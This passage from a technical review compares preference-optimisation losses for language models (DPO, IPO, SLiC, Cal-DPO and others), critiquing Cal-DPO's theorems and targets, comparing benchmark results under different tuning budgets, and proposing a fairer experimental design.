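The first part is IPO's loss up to a constant factor, with the target margin doubled from 1/(2β) to 1/β. Only the second part depends on the absolute level of the two log-ratios, and it is zero when they sum to zero. The DPO term adds little. At the start of training with β = 0.1, it contributes −0.5 to the derivative with respect to a, while the squared terms contribute −10. Cal-DPO is therefore much closer to IPO with a penalty on the average log-ratio than to DPO.

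A policy can reach Cal-DPO's targets and still give the rejected response the higher probability, as with IPO, so it may not be calibrated in SLiC's sense.

Xiao and colleagues also add the squared terms to IPO and SLiC, giving Cal-IPO and Cal-SLiC. In Cal-SLiC, the hinge is zero at the squared terms' target margin of 1/β, so both parts of the loss can be minimised together. In Cal-IPO, IPO's own target margin is only 1/(2β), so the minimum lies between the two targets, at 2/(3β), or 6.7 when β = 0.1. Both calibrated versions did better than the originals on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. But adding the squared terms to IPO raises the target margin as well as penalising the average log-ratio, so the IPO comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of an absolute target.

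### What the two theorems establish

Xiao and colleagues support the method with two theorems about an idealised loss that averages over all of the reference model's responses and uses their true rewards.

The first theorem compares the DPO-like term with weighted supervised training, which imitates responses in proportion to their exponentiated reward. Both have the same optimum, the RLHF policy π*. According to the theorem, the DPO-like term also pushes down responses that the policy favours more than π* does. In the exact average, however, this extra part of the gradient is

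Σ_y π(y|x)·∇log π(y|x) = ∇Σ_y π(y|x) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to one. The two gradients are therefore identical. They differ only when training estimates the average from a few responses, as it does with pairs.

According to the second theorem, Cal-DPO's loss is an upper bound on KL(π ‖ π*), the divergence that RLHF minimises. If so, lowering the loss would bring the policy towards π* in the same sense as RLHF. The proof starts from a valid bound that contains the sum of squared errors over all responses. It then replaces this sum with an average weighted by the reference policy's probabilities, which gives almost no weight to responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

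With that change, the bound can fail. Suppose all rewards are zero, so π* equals the reference, and the reference gives one response a probability of 0.001. Suppose a policy raises this probability to 0.5 and scales down all the others by the same factor. KL(π ‖ π*) is then 2.76, but the idealised Cal-DPO loss is only 1.20. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee against drift towards responses that the reference hardly ever produces.

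### Targets that no policy can meet

The definition of calibration also leaves out the normalising term, log Z(x). In DPO this term cancels between the two responses, but in Cal-DPO it does not, because the squared terms treat each response separately. Xiao and colleagues include log Z(x) in their general formula for the implicit reward but drop it from the calibration loss.

In the example with responses A, B and C, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, calibration requires multiplying these probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48. These sum to Z(x) = 2.79, but probabilities must sum to 1. At the exact optimum, each log-ratio is therefore lower than its calibrated target by log Z(x), or 1.03. The targets are attainable only if the rewards make Z(x) equal to 1.

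Cal-DPO's assigned rewards of +1/2 and −1/2 don't avoid this problem. They set target log-ratios of +1/(2β) and −1/(2β), which average zero. When both responses in each pair come from the reference model, the average log-ratio over all responses is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative for every policy except the reference itself. The reference's log-ratios are all zero, so it misses the targets too, and no policy can meet them all.

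Suppose the reference model puts half its probability on good responses and half on bad ones, and each pair contains one of each. At β = 0.1, Cal-DPO aims to make every good response e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the reference does. But the good responses already have half the probability, so their total can at most double. RLHF with the same rewards would give the good responses a log-ratio of +0.69 and the bad ones −9.31. The margin between these is 10, which matches Cal-DPO's target, but Cal-DPO's squared terms still give this solution a loss of 37.

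The derivation in the paper's appendix also assumes that both responses come from the reference model. It then lets β approach zero to obtain the loss for pairs, but doesn't address the conflict, which grows as β shrinks. Xiao and colleagues typically use a β of 0.001 in their experiments, so the targets are +500 and −500. Most responses can't reach a log-ratio of +500, because no probability can exceed 1. For example, if the reference model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 0.5, the log-ratio can't exceed 139.

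This doesn't make Cal-DPO a bad training method. Expanding the squares shows what the distant targets do:

−(a − b)/β + a² + b² + constant

The first part pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal, constant strength, as in the linear loss f(z) = −z. The squares pull both log-ratios back towards zero. At β = 0.001, if the chosen response's log-ratio has fallen to −50 and the rejected one's to −100, the upward push on the chosen response has grown to 1.1 times its initial strength and the downward push on the rejected one has shrunk to 0.8 times. Cal-DPO then works much like the methods that give rejected responses less weight. This may be why Xiao and colleagues found that a small β usually works best, even though no policy could reach the targets.

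The conflict also applies to averages over many responses, but a training set usually contains only one or two pairs per prompt. A model can raise the log-probability of one response from −100 to −95 while barely lowering the probability of any other. It can therefore come close to moderate targets by memorising its training pairs, without becoming calibrated on new responses.

Another weakness is that the rewards come from labels, not from any measurement of quality. Every pair gets a reward gap of 1, whether the preference is obvious or barely noticeable. Rho raised the same objection to IPO's uniform margin, but absolute targets make the problem worse. When both responses are good, IPO only requires a gap between them, while Cal-DPO also trains the model to make the rejected one less likely than it was under the reference. A response that wins one comparison and loses another has two opposite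 targets. Xiao and colleagues' loss can use real rewards where a dataset has them, which would remove this weakness, but the loss would still lack the log Z(x) term.

### Results on reasoning, summaries and dialogue

Xiao and colleagues ran their main comparison on Zephyr-7b-sft, a supervised 7-billion-parameter model, using preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Under Cal-DPO, the chosen responses' log-ratios kept rising and stayed positive, so the method prevented the likelihood displacement that DPO caused on the same data. They saw the same contrast on TL;DR.

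The table shows percentage scores on four benchmarks. GSM8K has grade-school maths problems, MATH has competition maths problems, and ARC has school science questions. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, mostly about format.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.13 | 2.04 | 3.21 | 58.28 |
| DPO | 21.76 | 1.36 | 10.49 | 61.26 |
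| f-DPO | 23.18 | 1.27 | 11.05 | 62.01 |
| IPO | 27.14 | 1.25 | 11.52 | 60.84 |
| SLiC | 33.74 | 1.38 | 12.45 | 55.38 |
| CPO | 33.06 | 2.15 | 13.32 | 57.00 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.87 | 2.42 | 21.72 | 63.23 |

f-DPO replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other divergences. CPO, short for Contrastive Preference Optimization, drops the reference model and adds a supervised term on the chosen response.

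DPO lowered the GSM8K score by 6 points and Cal-DPO raised it by almost 7. With 1,319 test problems, that difference is far too large to be sampling noise. But Cal-DPO's lead over SLiC is only about 15 problems, less than the standard error of either score. The MATH scores are all below 2.5%, so they are weak evidence of which method is better at mathematics. Cal-DPO's clearest lead is on IFEval, where it scored 8 points above the next best method. On three other benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, it beat DPO by 0.3 to 1.7 points.

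Xiao and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for summaries and dialogues. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred this model's outputs to those of the supervised model and to the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | TL;DR, against supervised model | TL;DR, against chosen | Dialogues, against supervised model | Dialogues, against chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2 | 57.6 | 69.3 | 59.4 |
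| f-DPO | 66.2 | 51.4 | 60.2 | 52.4 |
| IPO | 72.2 | 56.5 | 63.2 | 55.1 |
| SLiC | 68.6 | 55.7 | 65.5 | 57.7 |
| CPO | 73.1 | 58.9 | 72.3 | 63.4 |
| DPO-Positive | 73.0 | 58.8 | 68.8 | 57.9 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 69.4 | 55.3 | 65.3 | 55.3 |
| Cal-DPO | 75.6 | 59.4 | 73.5 | 64.6 |

Cal-DPO came first in every column, but its lead over CPO against the chosen responses was only 0.5 points on TL;DR and 1.2 on the dialogues. Without error bars or repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether leads this small are reliable.

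In the last test, GPT-2 Large had to complete IMDb film reviews so that they sounded positive. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Cal-DPO's average reward was 0.645, compared with 0.617 for DPO, 0.626 for PPO and 0.632 for DPO-Positive, the best of the other methods. Its text also had the lowest perplexity under GPT-2, 32.3 compared with 34.2 for DPO, so the model didn't gain reward by writing less fluent text.

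### Which SLiC nearly matched Cal-DPO

SLiC's GSM8K score is surprising if absolute targets are what protects mathematical performance. Xiao and colleagues give SLiC's loss as a hinge loss with a reference model. This loss depends only on the margin, so by their argument SLiC should fail in the same way as DPO.

The score almost certainly comes from a different loss. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) had reported GSM8K and ARC scores for the same starting model and for DPO, IPO, CPO and SLiC-HF. All ten figures match those in the Cal-DPO paper to two decimal places. The model list in SimPO's GitHub repository confirms that both studies started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, and the trained baselines are available on Hugging Face. So Xiao and colleagues probably reused these models or their published scores.

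Meng and colleagues used the original SLiC-HF loss with the chosen response as the target of its supervised term, so their version directly trains the model to give that response a high probability. Both losses in the near tie on GSM8K therefore act on absolute probability. The result supports the idea that the absolute probability of the chosen response matters, but weakens the case that matching a target reward helps more than simply raising that probability.

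The SimPO results also include two methods that Xiao and colleagues left out, both of which scored higher than Cal-DPO on GSM8K. KTO, which compares each response with a shared baseline and needs no pairs, scored 38.51. ORPO, which combines supervised training on the chosen response with a comparison of the two responses' odds, scored 42.15. On ARC, Cal-DPO scored 63.23, higher than KTO (62.37) and ORPO (61.01).

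### Other ways to keep the chosen response likely

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference. Its loss is

L = −log σ(β·(a − b − λ·max(0, −a)))

When a is positive, the extra term is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. When a is negative, the expression inside the sigmoid becomes β·((1 + λ)·a − b), so the chosen response has 1 + λ times the weight of the rejected one (ten times at λ = 9). DPO-Positive aims to keep the chosen response's log-ratio from falling below zero, but sets no other target for either response. It does not need the value of Z(x).

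The most common alternative adds −λ·log π(y_w|x) to DPO's loss. Unlike DPO-Positive, this term always pushes up the chosen response's probability, however likely the response already is. It doesn't set a target value for that probability, so it can't create contradictory training targets as Cal-DPO does.

In Xiao and colleagues' tests, neither method consistently beat DPO. Against the dataset's chosen responses, DPO-Positive's win rate was 1.2 points higher than DPO's on TL;DR and 1.4 points lower on the dialogues. Adding the likelihood term lowered the win rate by 2.3 points on TL;DR and 4.1 points on the dialogues. Mathematics would be a fairer test than these open-ended tasks, but Xiao and colleagues report no GSM8K or MATH scores for either method.

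The supervised term is also a weak substitute for training on comparisons. In the SLiC-HF study, Zhao and colleagues measured how often their ranking model scored the summarization model's outputs above human-written summaries. Continued supervised training on only the chosen summaries from the TL;DR comparisons raised this rate from 45% to 52%, while training with the hinge loss on the same human comparisons raised it to 83%. Continued supervised training on the best of eight samples raised it to 65%, but adding this to SLiC-HF brought no further gain.

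Noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), a 2024 method by Huayu Chen and colleagues, treats each response as a separate classification problem. For pairs, its loss is

L = −log σ(βa) − ½·log σ(−βa) − ½·log σ(−βb)

The first two terms push the chosen response's log-ratio, a, in opposite directions. They balance where σ(βa) = 2/3, so a = log(2)/β. The last term pushes the rejected response's log-ratio down without limit, but its gradient shrinks as the log-ratio falls.

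At β = 1, NCA's optimum doubles the probability of chosen responses and gives rejected ones none. In the example where good and bad responses each have half of the reference's probability, this is a valid distribution, because the good responses end up with all of the probability. NCA can therefore set an absolute level for the chosen response that still lets probabilities sum to one. At β = 0.1, however, the target log-ratio for the chosen response is about 6.9, a thousandfold increase in probability, and the probabilities can no longer sum to one. The comparison suggests that the problem with Cal-DPO is its particular targets, not training each log-ratio separately.

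### The evidence on mathematics

The argument for absolute targets is strongest for questions with one right answer. When two responses are nearly identical, as with "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5", which differ by one token, the correct one can lose probability even as the margin between them grows. Meng and colleagues give this as one possible reason preference training harms performance in mathematics, and credit the idea to the work on DPO-Positive.

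Their results allow a wider test than the Cal-DPO paper's. They trained four models on UltraFeedback prompts, two from supervised base models and two from models that already had extensive instruction tuning. The table gives GSM8K scores in per cent. The last four methods include a supervised term on the chosen response.

| Method | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B instruct |
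|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| IPO | 27.1 | 39.4 | 22.7 | 58.2 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| KTO | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| SLiC-HF | 33.7 | 39.7 | 48.8 | 66.6 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| RRHF | 4.8 | 37.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 |

On both Llama 3 models, the supervised term made a large difference. The four methods that include it ended within 4 points of the starting model, while DPO, IPO, SimPO and KTO lost between 7 and 24 points. The Mistral instruct model shows no such pattern, and most methods changed its score by less than 4 points.

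RRHF on the Mistral base model is an exception. Its loss combines a hinge on length-normalised log-probabilities with the same supervised term as SLiC-HF, yet its mathematics score collapsed to 4.8, so a supervised term doesn't guarantee that training preserves mathematical ability. The search for RRHF's settings covered weights from 0.1 to 10 for this term, so a low weight may have contributed. Meng and colleagues write that only ORPO avoids a drop in every setting, but in their results it lost about 4 points on each of the two instruct models.

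Another possible explanation for the supervised term's success is that models trained with it learn less from the preferences. On the Llama 3 instruct model, DPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 40.3%, while SLiC-HF, ORPO and CPO, which include the term, reached only 26.9%, 28.5% and 28.9%. A method that barely changes a model will also preserve its mathematical ability. But this can't explain all the results, because on the Mistral base model ORPO almost equalled DPO's chat win rate (14.7% against 15.1%) and had nearly twice its GSM8K score.

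Cal-DPO would be more valuable than a supervised term if it could improve both conversation and mathematics. Xiao and colleagues report higher AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Cal-DPO than for DPO at each stage of training on UltraFeedback. Their evidence on mathematics, however, comes only from the Mistral base model. Scores for the methods with a supervised term varied most on that model, from 4.8 to 42.2, so one good score there is weak evidence about other models.

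It is also unclear whether likelihood displacement causes the drop in mathematics scores. UltraFeedback consists mainly of general instructions, so its chosen responses are rarely solutions to problems like those in GSM8K. Xiao and colleagues explain Cal-DPO's gains by noting that chosen responses in mathematical reasoning are usually correct, but this would matter most if the training pairs were mathematical. Meng and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including the training data, the hyperparameters and a mismatch between the chat formats used in training and testing.

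## Whether the choice among the three losses matters in practice

Most of the remedies so far change the loss. Some researchers suspect that many of the reported gains come instead from comparing a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one. If so, DPO, SLiC and IPO should give about equally good models once β and the learning rate are tuned for each.

### Six losses on one summarisation task

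The GPO experiments were an early test of whether the choice of loss matters, and six losses reached similar peaks at a similar KL divergence. Tang and colleagues trained small T5 models for 20,000 steps each, with two constant learning rates and a range of β values. Every 2,000 steps, they used the preference model that had labelled the training pairs to compare the trained models' summaries of 256 posts with those of a strong fixed opponent.

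Tang and colleagues estimated the best win rate each loss could reach at a given β by taking the 90th percentile of its win rates during training. By this measure, IPO's squared loss and the truncated squared loss did best near β = 1, and most of the others near β = 10. The losses hardly differed at small β, but at large β the two squared losses moved the model least from its starting point, the hinge loss moved it further, and the logistic and exponential losses moved it furthest.

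The quadratic approximation predicts that DPO needs twice the β of GPO's version of IPO, so a tenfold difference is larger than expected. Performance may change little near the best β, since a separate plot of the DPO runs shows the best results at a β of about 1.

In the test with human labels, a PaLM 2 judge compared 2,000 summaries with those of the supervised model, and the losses again reached similar peaks. The results were also close when the losses were compared directly with each other at β = 0.1.

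Tang and colleagues also reproduced Azar and colleagues' three-response bandit. At β = 1, the logistic and exponential losses put nearly all probability on one response, while the hinge and squared losses did not. They found no matching difference in quality on summarisation, and note that real preferences are almost never as one-sided as those in the bandit. But their study covers only one task and leaves out SLiC's supervised term.

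### Wrong labels

Mislabelled pairs might show the differences among the losses more clearly, because IPO's slope grows without limit as a pair's margin moves the wrong way. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analysed DPO, IPO and the hinge form of SLiC on data where each label is flipped with probability ε. They cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in the Helpful and Harmless data are wrong.

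At the start of training, every pair has the same weight. If a correctly labelled pair pushes the model in some direction g, the same pair with a flipped label pushes it in the direction −g. The average push is

(1 − ε)·g − ε·g = (1 − 2ε)·g

With 30% of labels flipped, the useful signal has 40% of its original strength, whichever loss produces it.

The theorem assumes that the model's embeddings of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, one for each preferred answer. Let N be the number of training pairs, d the number of dimensions and γ a measure of how tight the clusters are. If the clusters are far enough apart and

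ε ≤ ½ − O(((2 + γ)/γ)·√(log N / N))

then, with high probability, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most a constant times exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))). In 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the exponential is about 0.02 at γ = 0.1 and practically zero at γ = 0.5. Errors should therefore stay rare until the noise comes close to 50%, and then rise towards one half. For loose clusters, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 6 times as many at 30% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

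The result covers only the early part of training, while the loss is still near its initial value. The longest training time it covers is inversely proportional to the loss's largest curvature, so it is eight times as long for DPO as for IPO.

Im and Li then trained all of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters with each loss, at noise levels from 0 to 50% in steps of 5 points, and averaged the results of 10 runs. The data came from Anthropic's tests of model behaviour, in which answers are only a few tokens long. One dataset, on willingness to make acausal trades, had two well-separated clusters, with centres 18.3 apart. The other was on a desire to remove safety precautions, and its centres were only 5.1 apart. All three losses followed the predicted pattern. Accuracy on the well-separated data fell little until the noise was high, while accuracy on the other dataset soon began to fall almost linearly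 towards 50%.

The separation of the data therefore mattered more than the choice of loss. But accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs with a positive margin, and the over-optimisation study found that this share is a poor predictor of the quality of a model's answers. Training also used the same learning rate and a β of 0.1 for all three losses, and lasted only two passes over the data. IPO's sensitivity to badly wrong margins may appear only with longer training.

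### Comparisons that tune each method

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison under equal tuning. It covers eight methods, generally with at least six values of β and up to four learning rates for each, and used about 651 GPU-days in total. Four of the methods are pairwise, meaning that their loss depends on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four, Cal-DPO, NCA, APO-Zero and ASFT, are pointwise and score each response separately. The study does not include SLiC.

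The table shows win rates in per cent at each method's best settings. GPT-4o judged a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's TL;DR summaries of 500 posts. The Arena-Hard scores are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Type | TL;DR, 3B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
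| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

The results for DPO and IPO differ by a single post on TL;DR and by 0.1 points on Arena-Hard, where each score has a margin of error of nearly 2 points. IPO's lower scores in the earlier AlpacaEval 2 tables may therefore be due more to its settings than to its loss.

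On the 8-billion-parameter model, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. If the ranking were random, this would happen one time in 70 (p = 0.014), because there are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the same split. With the 3-billion-parameter model the groups mostly overlapped, and on TL;DR nearly every method scored above 90%, which left little room for differences.

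Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use up some of the model's capacity. A pointwise loss can change when the scores of all responses to a prompt rise or fall together, so the model has to learn their general level as well as their order. If this is right, DPO's insensitivity to such shifts is an advantage in conversation, though the calibration view treats it as a defect. Absolute targets should suit mathematics better than conversation, but the pairwise methods again matched or beat the pointwise ones when the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 53,000 pairs of mathematical solutions.

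The best settings help to explain why DPO and IPO did equally well.

| Best β | TL;DR, Llama 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 8B | UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| IPO | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |

When IPO's regularization parameter is 0.001, its target margin is 500. If a pair on the 8-billion-parameter model has reached a margin of 100, IPO's gradient for that pair is still at 80% of its initial strength, and DPO's, with a β of 0.003, is at 85%. Until margins get much larger, the two losses train the model in nearly the same way, and IPO's finite target, its main theoretical advantage, has little effect.

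These β values are far below the 1 to 10 that worked best in the GPO experiments. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for one pass, while 20,000 steps at GPO's batch size of 32 cover 640,000 pairs, or several passes through the summarisation data. Longer training may need a larger β to keep the model from drifting too far.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested more losses with less tuning. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on pairs generated from GSM8K's training problems, using DPO and 19 other losses, including IPO, a hinge loss and Cal-DPO, with five random seeds for each loss. None of the 19 was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%, and SimPO was significantly worse at 38.2%.

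This is weaker evidence of equality than it seems. To avoid false positives across 19 comparisons, Li required a p-value below 0.0026, and DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. A loss therefore had to lead by roughly 6 points to pass this threshold, so ORPO's lead of 4.1 points, with a p-value of 0.013, was not counted as significant.

Neither DPO nor IPO scored consistently higher in Li's other runs. At 1.5 billion parameters, IPO scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, a difference several times the variation between seeds. At 7 billion, where Li trained only a small set of added weights, IPO scored 81.4% and DPO 83.9%, a difference less than twice its standard error.

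The settings of a single loss can matter far more than the choice among losses. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five sizes of Qwen3 model with DPO over a grid of learning rates and β values. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best model would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. The best model was only 176 points above the supervised model it started from, and the worst was below it. The gap between best and worst depends on how wide a grid one searches, and each setting was run with only one seed, but no difference between tuned DPO and IPO is nearly as large.

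Good settings also transferred badly between model sizes and datasets. The best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of the nine shared settings for the 4-billion-parameter model. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best setting on one preference dataset was the worst on UltraFeedback. A study that copies its baseline's settings from another model or dataset can therefore make the baseline look much worse than it is.

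### What current recipes use

In the recipe for Instella-MoE, DPO is a short stage between supervised training and reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues trained for three quarters of a pass through the preference pairs, or about 440 steps. The learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁸, less than a thousandth of the rate in supervised training. They set β to 5.0, as in the LFM2 report.

The initial drop in accuracy came from load balancing, which spreads tokens evenly over the model's experts. It changed the lower-ranked experts chosen for each token as well as the top-ranked one. Each token goes to six experts, and the overlap between the sets chosen before and after DPO was 0.42 with load balancing and 0.94 without it, where 1 means identical sets.

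Liu and colleagues had set up load balancing for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. Its main mechanism adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score and updates it between steps at a fixed rate of 0.001, even when the learning rate is so low that the model's other parameters barely move. These updates don't depend on the preference loss, so training with IPO or a hinge loss would presumably have run into the same problem. A developer who saw only the drop in accuracy might have blamed DPO and tried a new loss.

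### How comparisons mislead

A common mistake is to assume that a comparison is fair because every method uses the same settings. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO with a new method using the same learning rate and the same β of 0.01, both taken from an earlier DPO recipe, and describes the comparison as fair. Shared settings can isolate the effect of a small change to one loss, but they don't allow a fair comparison of losses on different scales. Li used a β of 0.1 throughout, which is at least 200 times the best value that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for Cal-DPO. Cal-DPO's failure to beat DPO in Li's runs is therefore weak evidence about the method.

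Searching a separate range for each loss is better, but it can still miss the best value. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) tries values from 0.01 to 1.0 for IPO. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests on UltraFeedback, the best value was 0.001, a tenth of the lowest value in that range. This comparison assumes that both studies add up log-probabilities in the same way.

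Studies differ on this point, and methods that average log-probabilities over tokens need a larger β than methods that sum them. For example, SimPO's best β on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 1.0. For two responses of 200 tokens each, this is equivalent to a β of 0.005 on summed log-probabilities, close to DPO's best value of 0.003. Averaging may also affect results directly. SimPO and ORPO, which both average, had the highest Arena-Hard scores in that comparison, but ASFT also averages and came last.

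Results for SLiC are particularly hard to compare because recent studies use both versions of its loss. Im and Li use the later hinge form, while *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* and *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) tune a weight on the supervised term, as in the original. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added a supervised term to ORPO's preference stage, ORPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 24.1% to 13.4%. If SLiC responds similarly, its low chat scores may come from the supervised term rather than the hinge.

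Many studies train each method only once, and even repeated runs can mislead. Li found that a bug in how his software passed on random seeds had made runs with different seeds identical, so the standard deviations were zero and the results looked perfectly reliable. After he fixed the bug, DPO's standard deviation at 3 billion parameters was 2 points.

The evaluation method can also change which loss ranks higher. In one of Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests on AlpacaEval 2, ORPO scored 24.1% and DPO 23.4% with a correction for length, but without it ORPO scored 17.8% and DPO 20.0%. Benchmarks with exact answers avoid the bias of model judges, but may test format instead of ability. Li's 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% on GSM8K when the answer had to appear in a fixed format, and 62.9% when it could appear anywhere in the text.

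### A test that would settle the question

A decisive test would have to separate the shape of the loss from the other differences between the methods. It could train models with the DPO, IPO and hinge losses, each with and without the supervised term, and run the hinge loss with and without a reference model. The first set of runs should all sum log-probabilities, and a second set could average them.

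Every version should have the same tuning budget, with ranges of β that correspond to similar margins. For example, a margin of 100 corresponds to a β of 0.02 for DPO, 0.005 for IPO and 0.01 for the hinge with a reference model. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, the range is too narrow. Short runs can reduce the compute needed for tuning. Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings of settings after 30% of training correlated with the final rankings at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. Validation loss is a poor way to choose a setting, since the setting with the lowest loss gave results about halfway between the best and the worst.

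The test should cover at least two model families and two kinds of preference data (general conversation and mathematics). Very small models are unsuitable because Mahadik and colleagues' two judge models largely agreed on the best settings for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but not for those with 0.6 billion.

After tuning, each loss needs new runs with different seeds. If the standard deviation of scores across seeds is 0.6 points, as it was for DPO in Li's main runs at 1.5 billion parameters, about 7 runs per loss give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the same test needs more than 60 runs per loss, so a study with a normal budget could detect only larger differences.

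The final evaluation should use prompts not used in tuning, length-corrected verdicts from at least two judge models, human ratings of a sample, and mathematical answers scored regardless of format. Researchers should also record the KL divergence from the starting model and the log-ratios of chosen responses throughout training, so that they can compare the losses at the same KL divergence. If the three losses then give equal quality in both conversation and mathematics, their shape matters little. If adding a supervised term improves mathematics without reducing quality in conversation, developers should care more about the absolute probability of chosen responses than about which of the three losses they use.
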